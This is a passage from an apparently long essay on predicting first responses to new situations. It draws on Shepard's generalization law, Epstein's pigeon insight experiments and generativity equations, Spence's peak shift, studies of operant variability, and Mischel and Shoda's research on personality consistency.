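The sceptic's conclusion that every new use of a word is a leap in the dark concerns whether the speaker's answer *agrees* with what she meant before. Someone who holds the creative view might welcome that conclusion, but the forecaster wants to know what she will say, and can confidently predict 125. For the man who forgets to carry, the forecaster should predict 115, whatever he means. The finiteness of dispositions also matters little here, because nobody will ever have to forecast a response to a number too long to read.

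### Opening the box

The answer 125 is a good bet partly because most adults have learned the same method. The woman adds 8 and 7, writes down 5 and carries 1, and then adds 6, 5 and 1. She has never seen this sum before, but she has taken each of these steps hundreds of times. Kripke's sceptic can raise the same doubt about the steps, as Kripke does for counting with his invented "quounting". But for her to answer 5, a familiar step would have to go differently this time, with nothing in the digits to explain the change. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, but the bet assumes it won't, just as people assume that brass will keep its shape overnight.

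Knowing the mechanism can also correct a forecast that fits every result in the record. Suppose somebody opens the sealed box and finds a rod joining the lever to the pointer, which explains the first three results, and a small peg that blocks the pointer at 3½. At notch 4 the pointer will stop at 3½, which differs from both rules' forecasts. The box had this tendency all along because the peg was already in place, but no number of trials at the first three notches would have revealed it.

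Predicting what a box will do by looking inside it still relies on past records, because people know what rods and pegs do from long experience of other rods and pegs. That record is much longer than the record of the one box. Forecasters can seldom inspect the mechanisms behind the behaviour of dogs and people, so they usually have to rely on how much the new situation resembles the old ones.

### Shepard's law

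Past cases help predict a new one only if they resemble it in the right respect. Jones, Maddox and Love give the example of someone deciding whether a snake is poisonous from what he knows about other snakes. Snakes with similar colours and markings may be a good guide, but relying on snakes of similar length could be fatal.

The American psychologist Roger Shepard looked for a general law about how far a learned response spreads. In one kind of experiment he drew on, a pigeon learns to peck at a light of one colour and then sees lights of other colours. The pigeon pecks less the more a light differs from the first. Wavelength is a poor measure of how different two colours look, because red and violet lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum but look more alike to people than either does to green. Shepard therefore used multidimensional scaling, in which a computer program places colours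 as points on a map, closer together the more readily a response to one carries over to the other. When the map is based on human judgements, the colours form a rough circle.

The method requires only that responses fall as distance on the map grows, and allows any shape of curve. In Shepard (1987), *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, the curve is approximately exponential. If *d* is the distance between two stimuli on the map, the probability that a response to one carries over to the other is:

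*g*(*d*) = e^(−*d*/*k*)

Here *k* measures how widely the response spreads. Each equal step away from the original stimulus multiplies the probability by the same factor. If the pigeon has a 60 per cent chance of responding to a colour one unit away, then *k* is about 2. Its chance falls to 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6) at two units and about 22 per cent at three.

Shepard also had an explanation for the shape. Suppose a goat eats a leaf of an unfamiliar shade of green and falls ill. Other leaves of the same kind are probably poisonous too, and that kind covers some stretch of the scale of greens. The goat knows that the stretch includes the leaf it ate, but not how long the stretch is or where it begins. A stretch four units long that includes the first leaf also includes a leaf one unit away in three quarters of its possible positions. A stretch two units long includes it in half of them, and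 a stretch of less than one unit can't include it. In general, the probability that a stretch of length *s* includes a leaf *d* units from the first is 1 − *d*/*s* if *d* is smaller than *s*, and zero otherwise.

To get the overall probability, one averages over all the lengths the stretch might have:

*g*(*d*) = ∫ *p*(*s*)(1 − *d*/*s*) d*s*, for *s* from *d* upwards

where *p*(*s*) is how likely each length is, given that the stretch includes the first leaf. As the distance grows, the short stretches drop out first, so the curve falls steeply and then flattens. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that any reasonable choice of starting probabilities gives a curve close to an exponential, and that the choice that assumes least gives exactly an exponential. In the goat's case, assuming least means that the probability of a length falls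 off as e^(−*s*/*k*). Long stretches are also more likely to include the first leaf, in proportion to their length, so *p*(*s*) is *s*e^(−*s*/*k*)/*k*², and the integral comes to e^(−*d*/*k*). The goat needn't do any of this arithmetic. Shepard's idea was that natural selection would favour animals that respond as if they had.

Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 of each. They told 2,406 Americans that the item in one picture had an invented enzyme and asked how likely it was that the item in another picture had it too, collecting 390,819 judgements. An exponential curve fitted about as well as a much more flexible one, but it accounted for only 52 per cent of the variation for animals, 32 per cent for fruits and 20 per cent for vegetables.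 A straight line did almost as well, with 50, 30 and 18 per cent. Much of the remaining variation was probably noise, since each pair had only about nine ratings. When the researchers split the vegetable ratings randomly into two halves, the correlation between the halves was only 0.19. On an older set of judgements of plain similarity, the exponential accounted for between 58 and 85 per cent of the variation and fitted clearly better than the straight line.

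The average shape holds up fairly well, but a forecaster also needs the distances. Marjieh and colleagues calculated the distances from people's judgements, then plotted those same judgements against the distances. Somebody who had mapped a few hundred pairs could probably use the map to forecast judgements about other pairs of the same pictures. But the law can't forecast a response to something that isn't on the map. To use it for the guide dog, the trainer would have to know how far an escalator is from a staircase for that dog, which the dog's record on kerbs and stairs doesn't show. The distances may also depend on the question, since a tomato may be close to a strawberry for somebody choosing colours but far from it for somebody making jam.

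The law also describes learning from a single example. When an animal has learned to respond to one colour and ignore a similar one, it often responds most to a third colour it has never seen, as Kenneth Spence's theory of discrimination learning implies.

Others doubt that the exponential shape reveals much about kinds of leaves. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, derives it from the lack of any special starting point on a scale of perceived difference. If an extra unit of distance always cuts the response by the same fraction, wherever the unit begins, the curve has to be exponential. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, obtain the law without a map. They measure the distance between two things as roughly the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of one into a description of the other. They acknowledge that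 this does not explain why things that seem close together tend to have similar properties at all, which is a much harder question. Shepard's answer was that the world contains natural kinds and that evolution has fitted animals' maps to them. If he is right, similarity works well in the sort of world that shaped the map, and there is less reason to trust it with things that world did not contain, such as escalators.

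### Inductive bias

The forecast for the sealed box depended on the starting odds, and the forecast for the pigeon depends on a map of colours. In a learner, whatever plays this part is called inductive bias. It makes the learner extend its data to new cases in one way rather than another that fits the data equally well. The word "bias" doesn't imply a fault here. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without any bias could not generalise. Suppose that there are ten new foods, each of them safe or unsafe, and that a learner treats all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely. After it has tried seven foods, eight patterns still fit. The eighth food is safe in four of them and unsafe in the other four, so the learner still can't predict it better than chance.

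A bias can limit which rules a learner is able to represent, or it can make the learner prefer some rules over others. A learner that can only draw straight lines has to answer 4 for the fourth notch of the box, because it can't represent the rival rule. A learner that can draw any curve but prefers simple ones will also answer 4, so nobody could use their answers up to that point to tell the two apart. If the pointer then moves to 10, only the second learner can switch to the rival rule.

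An assumption about where examples come from can also act as a bias. Suppose somebody has chosen a set of numbers between 1 and 100, and gives 20, 40, 70 and 90 as examples. "Even numbers" and "multiples of ten" both fit, but there are 50 even numbers and only ten multiples of ten. If the examples are random draws from the set, these four are (50 ÷ 10)⁴ = 625 times as likely under "multiples of ten". So a record can favour one of two rules even when both fit it perfectly. If the examples were instead drawn at random from 1 to 100 and happened to belong to the set, they are equally likely under both rules, and the record favours neither. Even with random draws from the set, the examples are slightly more likely under "multiples of ten except 50 and 60" than under "multiples of ten", so the learner still needs starting odds that count heavily against such exceptions.

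Forecasting a first response involves two biases, because the dog extends its training to the escalator in some way and the trainer extends the dog's record in some way. Unless she is lucky, she will be right only if the two agree. If the dog has learned to stop at changes of level and she has written "stops at stairs and other steps", her forecast for the metal plate may fail even though both rules fit the file. The dog's bias is part of how the dog is now, so the dispositional view can count it among the things that exist before the response. It just isn't in the file. (Training a language model again with a different seed raises the same problem.)

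The trainer can base her starting odds on other dogs. If she has taken a hundred dogs from the same school to their first escalator and ninety stopped at the plate, 9 to 1 is a sensible starting point for the next dog. This relies on similarity between dogs, which may be easier to judge than similarity between escalators and stairs. She can also look for a harmless case in which the rival rules predict different behaviour. If she lays a metal strip across a flat corridor and the dog stops at it, the dog isn't responding to changes of level alone, and she has better reason to expect it to stop at the plate.

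## Has new behaviour in animals been predicted from earlier learning?

The trainer who lays a metal strip across a corridor to test a dog knows only part of its history, and she can't raise the same dog again in a different way to see what changes. In a laboratory, psychologists can give similar animals different training and then put them all in a situation that is new to them. If first responses come from existing tendencies, the animals should respond differently, and someone who knows what each one learned should be able to predict how.

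### Köhler's chimpanzees

The best-known experiment of this kind was a reply to Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. In one test he hung a banana out of reach in the corner of a room and left a small wooden crate about two and a half metres away. Six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed. One of them, Sultan, paced about for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the spot below the banana, jumped from it and pulled the banana down.

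Köhler called this insight, meaning that the animal had grasped how the parts of the problem fitted together. His evidence was that the animal paused, started suddenly and then carried out the solution smoothly to the end. Edward Thorndike's cats, by contrast, had escaped from puzzle boxes by scrambling about until they found the latch by accident, and had got faster over many trials.

But Köhler knew little about what his chimpanzees had done with boxes before he tested them. Herbert Birch showed in 1945 how much such earlier experience could matter. Most of his young chimpanzees, which had hardly ever handled sticks, failed to rake in food with one. After playing with sticks for three days, they did it quickly.

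### Teaching pigeons the parts

In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) gave the box problem to pigeons whose relevant experience they had controlled. They guessed beforehand that solving it requires two skills, pushing objects towards targets and climbing on one object to reach another. Pigeons normally do neither, so any pigeon with these skills would have learned them in the laboratory.

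Birds with the full training learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which the experimenters moved around the base of the chamber wall. The three birds that later did best took one, four and eight weeks to become good at this. In separate sessions, the birds learned to climb onto a box fixed to the floor and peck a toy banana hanging above it. The experimenters also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. Pushing the box never earned food while the banana was there. In the test, the banana hung 41 centimetres above the floor near the wall, the box stood somewhere else, and there was no green spot.

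Eleven pigeons took part, with five kinds of training:

| Training | Birds | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a target, climbing and pecking, no reward for jumping or flying | 4 | All solved it, three of them in under two minutes |
| The same, but still inclined to jump and fly | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, and solved it after about seven |
| Climbing and pecking, aimless pushing | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one happened to stop under the banana after more than 14 minutes, then climbed and pecked |
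| Climbing and pecking, no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking the banana, no climbing | 2 | Failed even with the box already under the banana; one stumbled onto it and fell off |

The three quickest birds behaved much alike. Each stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between the banana and the box, and then rather suddenly began to push the box. It kept looking at the banana and correcting the box's path, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, Epstein (1985) gives their times as 49, 67 and 101 seconds. The fourth bird took 24 minutes, the first 20 of them under 1,000 watts of filming lights. After the experimenters dimmed the lights, it needed just under four more minutes.

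Six of the eleven birds reached the banana, including all five that had learned both to push towards a target and to climb. If training made no difference, the chance that all five would be among the six is 1 in 77. That is fairly strong evidence, for so few birds, that training made a difference, but the evidence about any single part of the training comes from only one or two birds.

The pigeons also solved the problem without practice. In *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving*, Epstein (1984) replies to a critic, Pastore, by comparing the pigeons with a canary that Pastore had tested on a similar problem decades earlier. The canary needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly to the right place, so its learning looks more like that of Thorndike's cats than that of Sultan.

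It is less obvious why the pigeons pushed the box towards the banana, when they had only ever pushed it towards a green spot. In a small pilot study, two birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot, but had never pecked the banana for food, did not push it towards the banana. After they had learned to peck the banana for food, they did. The banana looked the same in both tests, so its resemblance to the spot can't explain the change. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the birds treated the banana and the spot alike because both had led to food. A forecaster couldn't identify this kind of similarity from appearance alone and would need to know the bird's history.

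### How generativity theory explains the pigeon

Epstein thought that the whole performance came from a few ordinary learning processes acting together, and he called this account generativity theory. Epstein (2014), in *On the orderliness of behavioral variability*, applies it to the pigeon moment by moment:

1. The bird has learned one set of responses to the box and another to the banana. It now sees both, in a new arrangement, so the responses compete and it looks confused.
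2. Stretching towards the banana brings no food and therefore weakens. This is extinction.
3. As that response fails, others that used to earn food in the same place come back. This is resurgence. Pushing soon wins, since jumping and flying had already stopped paying.
4. The bird pushes towards the banana, and by doing so it gradually produces a scene it knows well, with the box under the banana.
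5. In that scene climbing and pecking have earned food, so it climbs and pecks. Epstein calls this automatic chaining, because one response accidentally produces the cue for the next.

On this account, the pigeon needs no plan. It doesn't push the box in order to climb on it, and it has no representation of the whole sequence before carrying it out.

Epstein discovered resurgence, the return of an older habit when newer ones stop working, through a result that baffled him. He and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner had paired a moving spot of light with food until two pigeons pecked at the spot. They then delivered light and food at random intervals, and over many sessions the pecking almost stopped. To get rid of the last few pecks, Epstein switched off the feeders. About fifteen minutes later one bird began pecking the spot more than 150 times a minute, and the other soon followed. It took him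 two years to find an explanation. The birds had probably developed other habits, such as turning or flapping, because food happened to follow them, and when these stopped working the birds went back to pecking. Nobody had seen the other habits because the birds were in closed boxes. If he is right, the tendency to peck lasted through many sessions in which the birds hardly pecked.

To make the theory more precise, Epstein wrote an equation for each process. In the versions that Epstein, in *Generativity Theory*, gives, *y* is the current probability of one behaviour and *y*′ that of another:

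- Extinction: next *y* = *y* − ε*y*
- Reinforcement: next *y* = *y* + α(1 − *y*)
- Resurgence, when λ is negative and *y*′ is falling: next *y* = *y* + (1 − *y*)(−λ)*y*′
- Automatic chaining, when λ is positive and *y*′ is rising: next *y* = *y* + (1 − *y*)λ*y*′

The constant ε sets how fast a behaviour weakens without reward, and α sets how fast it strengthens with reward. The constant λ describes how one behaviour affects another. A computer applies all four equations to the probabilities of all the behaviours, then applies them again to the results, and repeats this many times. This produces smooth curves that show how likely each behaviour is from moment to moment.

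### Two strings and a pair of pliers

Epstein also applied the equations to people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier devised. Two long strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other. The task is to tie their ends together, and the person may use an object lying on a table, such as a pair of pliers. The solution is to tie the object to one string, set it swinging, fetch the other string, and catch the first as it swings back.

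Most people start by pulling one string towards the other. Suppose the probability of pulling is 0.8 and ε is 0.1. Since pulling doesn't work, its probability drops to 0.72. If the probability of tying the object to a string starts at 0.1, and λ between pulling and tying is −0.2, the failure of pulling raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.72, or about 0.23. An object on the end of a string tends to swing, so tying also makes swinging more likely. If the probability of swinging starts at 0.05 and λ between tying and swinging is 0.5, it rises to about 0.16. These numbers are invented, but Epstein's curves for a short object show the same order, with pulling becoming less likely, then tying and swinging becoming more likely in turn, before the person connects the strings.

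The theory predicts that a long object will make the puzzle harder. People use long things for reaching, so the probability of reaching with the object rises quickly, and the probabilities of the useful behaviours stay low until it falls. No object was long enough to reach the other string. Epstein found that people with a short object usually solved the puzzle within a minute or two, while those with a long one had great difficulty and some never solved it.

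The equations do not contain any information about what people do with long objects. Epstein supplied it through the starting probabilities and the constants, which he chose to suit each object. The equations then determine how the competition between behaviours develops. The "probabilities" are unusual because those of competing behaviours can add up to more than 100 per cent. Epstein takes this as a sign that the person will feel confused. People his team interrupted at such moments reported frustration and had little idea what they would do next, but he describes this support as anecdotal.

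### Predicted or fitted afterwards?

Epstein and colleagues had guessed before the box experiment which skills a pigeon would need, so they could have been wrong about the groups. But they arrived at the step-by-step account afterwards, by watching recordings over and over, often in slow motion. In *Skinner, Creativity, and the Problem of Spontaneous Behavior*, Epstein (1991) admits that he had been dividing each performance into segments that suited his principles.

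A later pigeon shows how loose the account could be. It learned to climb, to push towards targets and to peck the banana in three separate kinds of session. It solved the problem in 59.5 seconds, but clumsily. It pushed the box past the banana, fiddled with it for nearly 18 seconds, climbed up facing the wrong way, stumbled, and pecked only when it happened to turn round. The first account could not explain this ending, because the sight of the box under the banana was supposed to prompt climbing, and the bird had never seen it before. Epstein therefore appealed to resurgence. By his own reasoning, the bird should have been inclined to climb as well as push at the start. It didn't climb then, and he wrote that he would expect to see this in replications.

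*Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires* (Epstein, 1987) describes how Epstein got a pigeon to combine four skills. The bird first had to fetch the box from behind a clear plastic door, and it finished the task in under four minutes. His ability to engineer such performances suggests that he understood what they required, but arranging for a bird to succeed is easier than predicting what it will do second by second.

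In a conference poster, *Quantitative Explorations of Generativity Theory*, Epstein, Veld and Zankich (2024) acknowledge that the theory's published predictions for pigeons and people were made after the fact. They then report a real-time test in which three people solved simple problems on a touch screen while the model predicted their behaviour and corrected itself from what they did. It predicted up to a second ahead, with accuracy above 80 per cent on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

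This is a small but real advance on fitting curves to old recordings. Kappa doesn't allow for people repeating themselves. If somebody changes buttons about once every ten seconds, predicting "the same button as now" for the next second is correct about nine times in ten, and the model would need to beat that rule. The model also works from a response that is already under way, whereas the guide dog's trainer wants a forecast before the dog reaches the escalator. No independent group had checked the equations by 2014, when Epstein wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody else had used them.

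### What other laboratories found

Other researchers have worked more on the box experiment than on the equations. The psychologist Luciano repeated part of the experiment with one pigeon in 1991. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, trained two more. One solved the problem on its first test in 166 seconds, and 86 per cent of its pushes moved the box closer to the banana. The other pushed the box for 20 minutes but never climbed onto it.

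Cook and Fowler reread the 1984 paper and saw that they had left out a step. Epstein's group had given no food for pushing when the green spot was absent. Without that step, the second bird had apparently learned to push until food arrived. After six sessions of corrected training, it solved the problem in 128 seconds. So the bird's training had caused its failure, but the researchers discovered this only because it failed.

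Cook and Fowler also devised a test to distinguish understanding from trained habit. Birds learned to push two boxes, one with a flat top and one with a funnel and metal knobs that made standing on it almost impossible. A bird that understood what the box was for should push only the flat one towards the banana. A bird relying on trained habits should push both, since pushing either had brought the same rewards. The results fit the second prediction better. In its first test, the bird that had succeeded at 166 seconds pushed the useless box 138 centimetres and the useful one 108, and did not reach the banana. Another bird reached the banana in all three of its tests with two boxes, but in the second it spent most of the first two minutes on the useless box. With only the flat box present, it reached the banana in 24 seconds.

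These results count against Köhler's explanation in the case of pigeons, but provide little evidence about Sultan. They also support the dispositional view more than success on the first problem alone would have, because the habits that let the birds solve that problem also predicted a mistake in a different one, and the birds made it.

The order and place of training can matter too. Neves Filho, Knaus and Taylor (2019), in *New Caledonian crows can interconnect behaviors learned in different contexts*, review earlier work in which rats had to dig through shavings to a hidden tunnel and then climb stairs to food. Rats that had learned both skills before the test solved it. Four rats first met the problem after learning only one skill, and failed. After they learned the other skill, only one of them solved it, by trial and error. Capuchin monkeys failed to combine two tool skills that they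 had learned in different places.

The researchers reasoned that if crows worked in the same way as rats and monkeys, they too should struggle after such training. Their crows had to open a door into another cage, fetch a stone from a box, and bring it back to drop into a machine that released food. The task needed six behaviours, and each crow had learned three or four, in different places and for different rewards. One crow that had learned four solved the problem anyway. The others with four failed at first but succeeded after training in one more related skill, so a forecast based on rats and monkeys would have been wrong about these crows.

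Roque (2024), in *Insight e recombinação de repertórios*, found 38 experimental studies since 1984 in which animals or people had to combine separately trained skills. Combining skills was central to solving the problems, but it did not always happen suddenly. Roque recommends standard methods to make studies easier to replicate. At present, a failure to combine skills could reflect the species, the training or an unreported detail of the experiment.

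### Spence's arithmetic

Predictions can be more precise when the novelty is much simpler, as when an animal learns to choose between two squares of different sizes and is then shown a size it has never seen. Köhler had tried something similar with hens, which learned to take grain from one of two grey papers. When he paired the correct grey with a new one that differed from it in the same direction (for example, a still lighter grey if the lighter paper had been correct), the hens mostly chose the new one. He concluded that they had learned a relation, such as "the lighter one".

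In 1937 the American psychologist Kenneth Spence showed that the hens' choice didn't require this. He supposed that reward creates a tendency to approach the rewarded stimulus, and that lack of reward creates a tendency to avoid the unrewarded one. Both tendencies spread to similar stimuli, and the animal's response to a stimulus depends on its tendency to approach it minus its tendency to avoid it. Shepard's law describes only one such curve of spreading, while Spence's theory combines two that overlap.

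Suppose an animal earns food at a square of size 1 and none at a smaller one of size 0, where each step up the scale multiplies the area by the same amount. Spence drew his curves differently, but bell-shaped ones with a width of 1.5 make the point. The tendency to approach has strength 1 at size 1, and the tendency to avoid has strength 0.8 at size 0. The net tendency at size *x* is then:

e^(−(*x* − 1)²/4.5) − 0.8e^(−*x*²/4.5)

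where 4.5 is twice the square of 1.5. This gives:

| Size | Approach | Avoidance | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Spence's theory predicts the animal's first response to two new choices. The animal should prefer size 2, which it has never seen, to the size that earned it food, because size 2 is further from the size that didn't. It should also prefer size 2 to size 3. An animal that had learned to choose the larger size would also make the first choice, but it would prefer size 3 to size 2.

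The clearest support for Spence's theory came from an experiment with pigeons. In 1959 Harley Hanson rewarded birds for pecking at a greenish light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres. Some of them also saw a light of 555 nanometres, which earned nothing. When he tested these birds with many colours, they pecked most at about 540, on the side away from the unrewarded light, and less at even shorter wavelengths. Psychologists call this peak shift. As the theory implies, the shift was smaller when the unrewarded light had been further from 550. But these birds pecked more at 540 than birds trained without the second light pecked at 550. The theory wrongly predicted that they would peck less, because it subtracts one tendency from another.

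Results with squares are more mixed. Margaret Kuenne found in 1946 that young children who had learned to choose by size kept doing so when the new pair was close in size to the old one, but chose at random when it was much larger or smaller. This fits Spence's theory of overlapping curves, since both tendencies are close to zero at sizes far from those used in training. But children of about six chose by relation at both distances. Olga Lazareva and colleagues reported in 2005 that pigeons trained on several pairs of sizes also chose by relation more often than Spence's theory predicts. Knowing that an animal has learned to prefer one size to another is therefore not enough to predict its choice. The prediction also depends on how the animal learned the preference, and perhaps on whether it can use language.

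She would also need the width of the curves. With a width of 1 instead of 1.5, the net tendencies at sizes 1 and 2 are about 0.51 and 0.50, and the preference for the new size disappears. Researchers can measure the width in a separate experiment before making the forecast. If they set it afterwards to fit the animal's choices, Spence's theory has the same weakness as Epstein's curves.

### Pigeons that earn food by being unpredictable

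In a 1985 experiment, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer rewarded pigeons for the variation from one occasion to the next that all these forecasts treat as an obstacle. *There Is Room for Conditioning in the Creative Process*, by Stahlman, Leising and colleagues, describes how the pigeons pecked short sequences on two keys and earned food only when a sequence differed from each of the last 50. Control birds received food just as often, whatever they pecked. The birds that had to vary their sequences varied them much more than the controls did, so the variation wasn't only a side effect of how often food came.

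With eight pecks there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences, so a bird that pecked at random would meet the rule about 82 per cent of the time without remembering anything. A bird that avoided repetition by memory would have to keep track of 50 sequences, which Stahlman and colleagues think doubtful.

Sequence length also helps distinguish random pecking from memory. Longer sequences are harder to remember, but a bird pecking at random is less likely to repeat them. If each sequence must differ from the last five, such a bird succeeds 72 per cent of the time with four pecks and 98 per cent with eight. Page and Neuringer's pigeons also did better with eight.

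Neuringer later made rats wait between lever presses. With waits of 20 seconds, rats that had to repeat a fixed sequence succeeded on about 5 per cent of trials, while rats that had to vary their sequences succeeded on about 65 per cent. Forgetting earlier presses made repetition much harder and seemed, if anything, to help variation. This suggests that the rats have something like a random generator, though it could be pseudorandom rather than based on objective chance, since both would produce much the same results.

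Epstein is suspicious of even this much. He drinks water with about half his meals and Diet Pepsi with the rest, so someone who only counted his drinks might conclude that he chooses at random. But he has peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches only with water, and anyone who knows this and watches him make one can predict the drink. He thinks claims that behaviour is random generally rest on missing information of this kind, though he had himself called behaviour partly random in 1991. The example is a good warning against inferring chance from an average, but it doesn't show that every choice can be predicted from such a cue. A pigeon that based its pecks on a recurring cue would tend to repeat itself and lose food, so the experimenters had rewarded the birds for pecking without relying on one.

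The variation can be useful in a new situation. In a study by Arnesen, rats earned food for handling objects such as a soup can in varied ways, while a control group earned it for handling them in any way. Both groups then met thirty objects with food hidden in or on them, and the rats that had learned to vary found more of it. Their earlier learning predicted how much they would try in an unfamiliar place, but not what they would try first. The result fits Donald Campbell's expectation that more varied attempts would produce more solutions.

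### A fly with nothing to look at

Rats among soup cans may vary their behaviour partly because they have plenty to react to. In a 2007 study of fruit flies, Alexander Maye and colleagues removed almost everything the animals could react to. They fixed each fly to a device that measured its attempts to turn, and surrounded it with a featureless white screen. In one condition, turning changed nothing the fly could see, but the flies still kept trying to turn left and right at irregular times.

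The flies' turns came in bunches separated by long gaps, which simple noise does not produce. If the turns were simple noise, the chance of a turn in the next moment would not depend on how long ago the last one was. With an average of one turn a second, a gap of more than ten seconds would occur only about once in 22,000 gaps. Maye and colleagues also found nonlinear structure in the record, meaning that the fly's next movements depended on its earlier ones in a way that no weighted sum of them could capture.

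They concluded that the fly's brain produces the variation itself and is unstable, so very small differences inside it can grow into different behaviour. This is good evidence against the idea that an animal's behaviour is only a response to its surroundings. But it doesn't settle whether chance plays any part, because a deterministic rule such as repeated doubling also magnifies small differences. Either way, someone who has studied these flies can predict that the next one will keep turning in front of a blank screen, and roughly how its turns will bunch together, but not which way it will turn a minute from now.

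## Do personality traits show most in situations people have never met?

Like the researchers who watched the flies, psychologists can often predict from personality how somebody will behave on the whole, but they do poorly on any particular occasion. The psychologist Walter Mischel made this difficulty famous in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), a review of earlier research. Most researchers had expected people to rank in roughly the same order on a trait from one situation to another, so that a girl who was more conscientious than her classmates in arithmetic lessons would also be more conscientious in the dining hall. Mischel found that the order changed a great deal.

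*Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes one of the studies behind this conclusion. In the 1920s, Theodore Newcomb observed 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to see how outgoing they were. He kept daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between one situation and another was about 0.14, where 1 would mean that the boys differed in exactly the same way in both, and 0 would mean that their behavior in one did not help predict their behavior in the other. By Mischel's account, Newcomb was shocked, lost interest in personality traits, and eventually became a social psychologist instead.

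Questionnaires did a little better. Mischel reported in 1968 that their correlation with what people did seldom rose above 0.3. This became known as the ceiling for personality measures, though others later put it nearer 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent of the differences between people and one of 0.4 for 16 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 per cent of the people who score above average for sociability will be more sociable than average at a given party, compared with 50 per cent if the scores had no predictive value.

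### What averaging can do

The usual reply is that a single occasion is a bad test. The psychologist Seymour Epstein (not the Epstein who trained the pigeons) argued in 1979 that researchers should average a person's behaviour over many occasions, as a teacher judges a pupil on many questions. An old formula gives the effect. If any two situations correlate at *r*, the average over *k* situations correlates with the average over *k* others at:

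*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average over *k* situations correlates with behaviour in one further situation at:

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With Newcomb's 0.14, the two formulas give:

| Situations averaged | Correlation with another such average | Correlation with one further situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

Epstein was right that people differ in stable ways, and we can find out which boys will be outgoing over a whole summer. But a first response happens on one occasion, so the correlation in the last column can never exceed √0.14, or about 0.37, however many situations the forecaster averages. Even this limit assumes that the new situation is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other.

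### A boy who shouts at adults

In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda compare averaging a person's behavior across situations to studying climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who knew only the averages would give up on forecasting the weather. They propose that a stable personality shows in stable if-then patterns. For example, one boy shouts if an adult warns him and is friendly if another child approaches him, while a second boy does the reverse. The boys may be equally aggressive on average, so the average would hide what is most characteristic of each.

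Mischel and Shoda's evidence came from another summer camp, for children aged 7 to 13, many of whom had problems with aggression. To find situations that mattered to the children, the researchers looked at how children and staff described people at the camp. These descriptions often included conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these the researchers picked five situations: another child teasing or provoking the child, another child approaching in a friendly way, and an adult praising the child, warning the child, or excluding the child from the group for a while. Observers then watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

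The researchers compared each child with the others in the same situation, which removed the effect of nearly everybody being more aggressive when teased than when praised. They split each child's encounters into two samples and checked whether the child's aggression rose and fell in the same situations in both. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. This pattern recurred in the second sample, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two. Child 28 was most aggressive when other children were friendly, and the correlation between that child's two samples was 0.49.

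If these ups and downs had been noise, the correlations would have averaged zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. When the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, the correlations for verbal aggression and compliance stayed about the same, at 0.48 and 0.45, so the children weren't just responding differently to pleasant and unpleasant treatment. The correlation for whining fell to 0.08, which could easily be chance.

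This is good evidence that the patterns exist, at least for aggression and compliance. It is weaker evidence that they help predict behavior on a particular occasion, since each point in a child's pattern was an average over repeated encounters. Both samples also contained the same five kinds of situation, so the camp study didn't test whether the patterns could predict a child's response to a sixth kind.

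Mischel and Shoda's theory does explain how such a forecast should work. In their account, features of a situation activate a person's ways of interpreting it, along with expectations, feelings, goals and skills, and these activate one another until the person acts. How easily each is activated and how they are connected stay constant. Suppose a boy like child 9 joins a football team and a referee shows him a yellow card for the first time. He will probably shout if he takes the card as a warning from an adult, but he may shrug if he takes it as part of the game, like a throw-in. The forecaster needs to know which familiar situation the new one resembles for him. The examples of the dog, the staircase and the escalator involve the same problem of judging how similar situations seem to another person.

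### A crack shot without a pistol

The philosopher William Alston thought that the dispute over Mischel's 1968 book had mixed up two kinds of description. In *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, he says a word like "cooperative" describes how often a person responds in a certain way. A cooperative person complies with a large proportion of reasonable requests, so it would be a contradiction to call a man very cooperative and say he rarely complies. Alston calls concepts of this kind T-concepts. By contrast, a person can have a need, ability, desire or belief and rarely act on it. A man can be a crack pistol shot and never fire because he doesn't own a pistol. Somebody may have a strong need for close relationships but rarely seek them out for fear of rejection.

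According to Alston, a desire leads to action only in combination with beliefs and abilities, and only if no stronger desire conflicts with it. A student may want both to go to a party and to finish a paper. Combined with her beliefs about where she can do each, these desires give her tendencies to walk in different directions, and she follows the stronger one.

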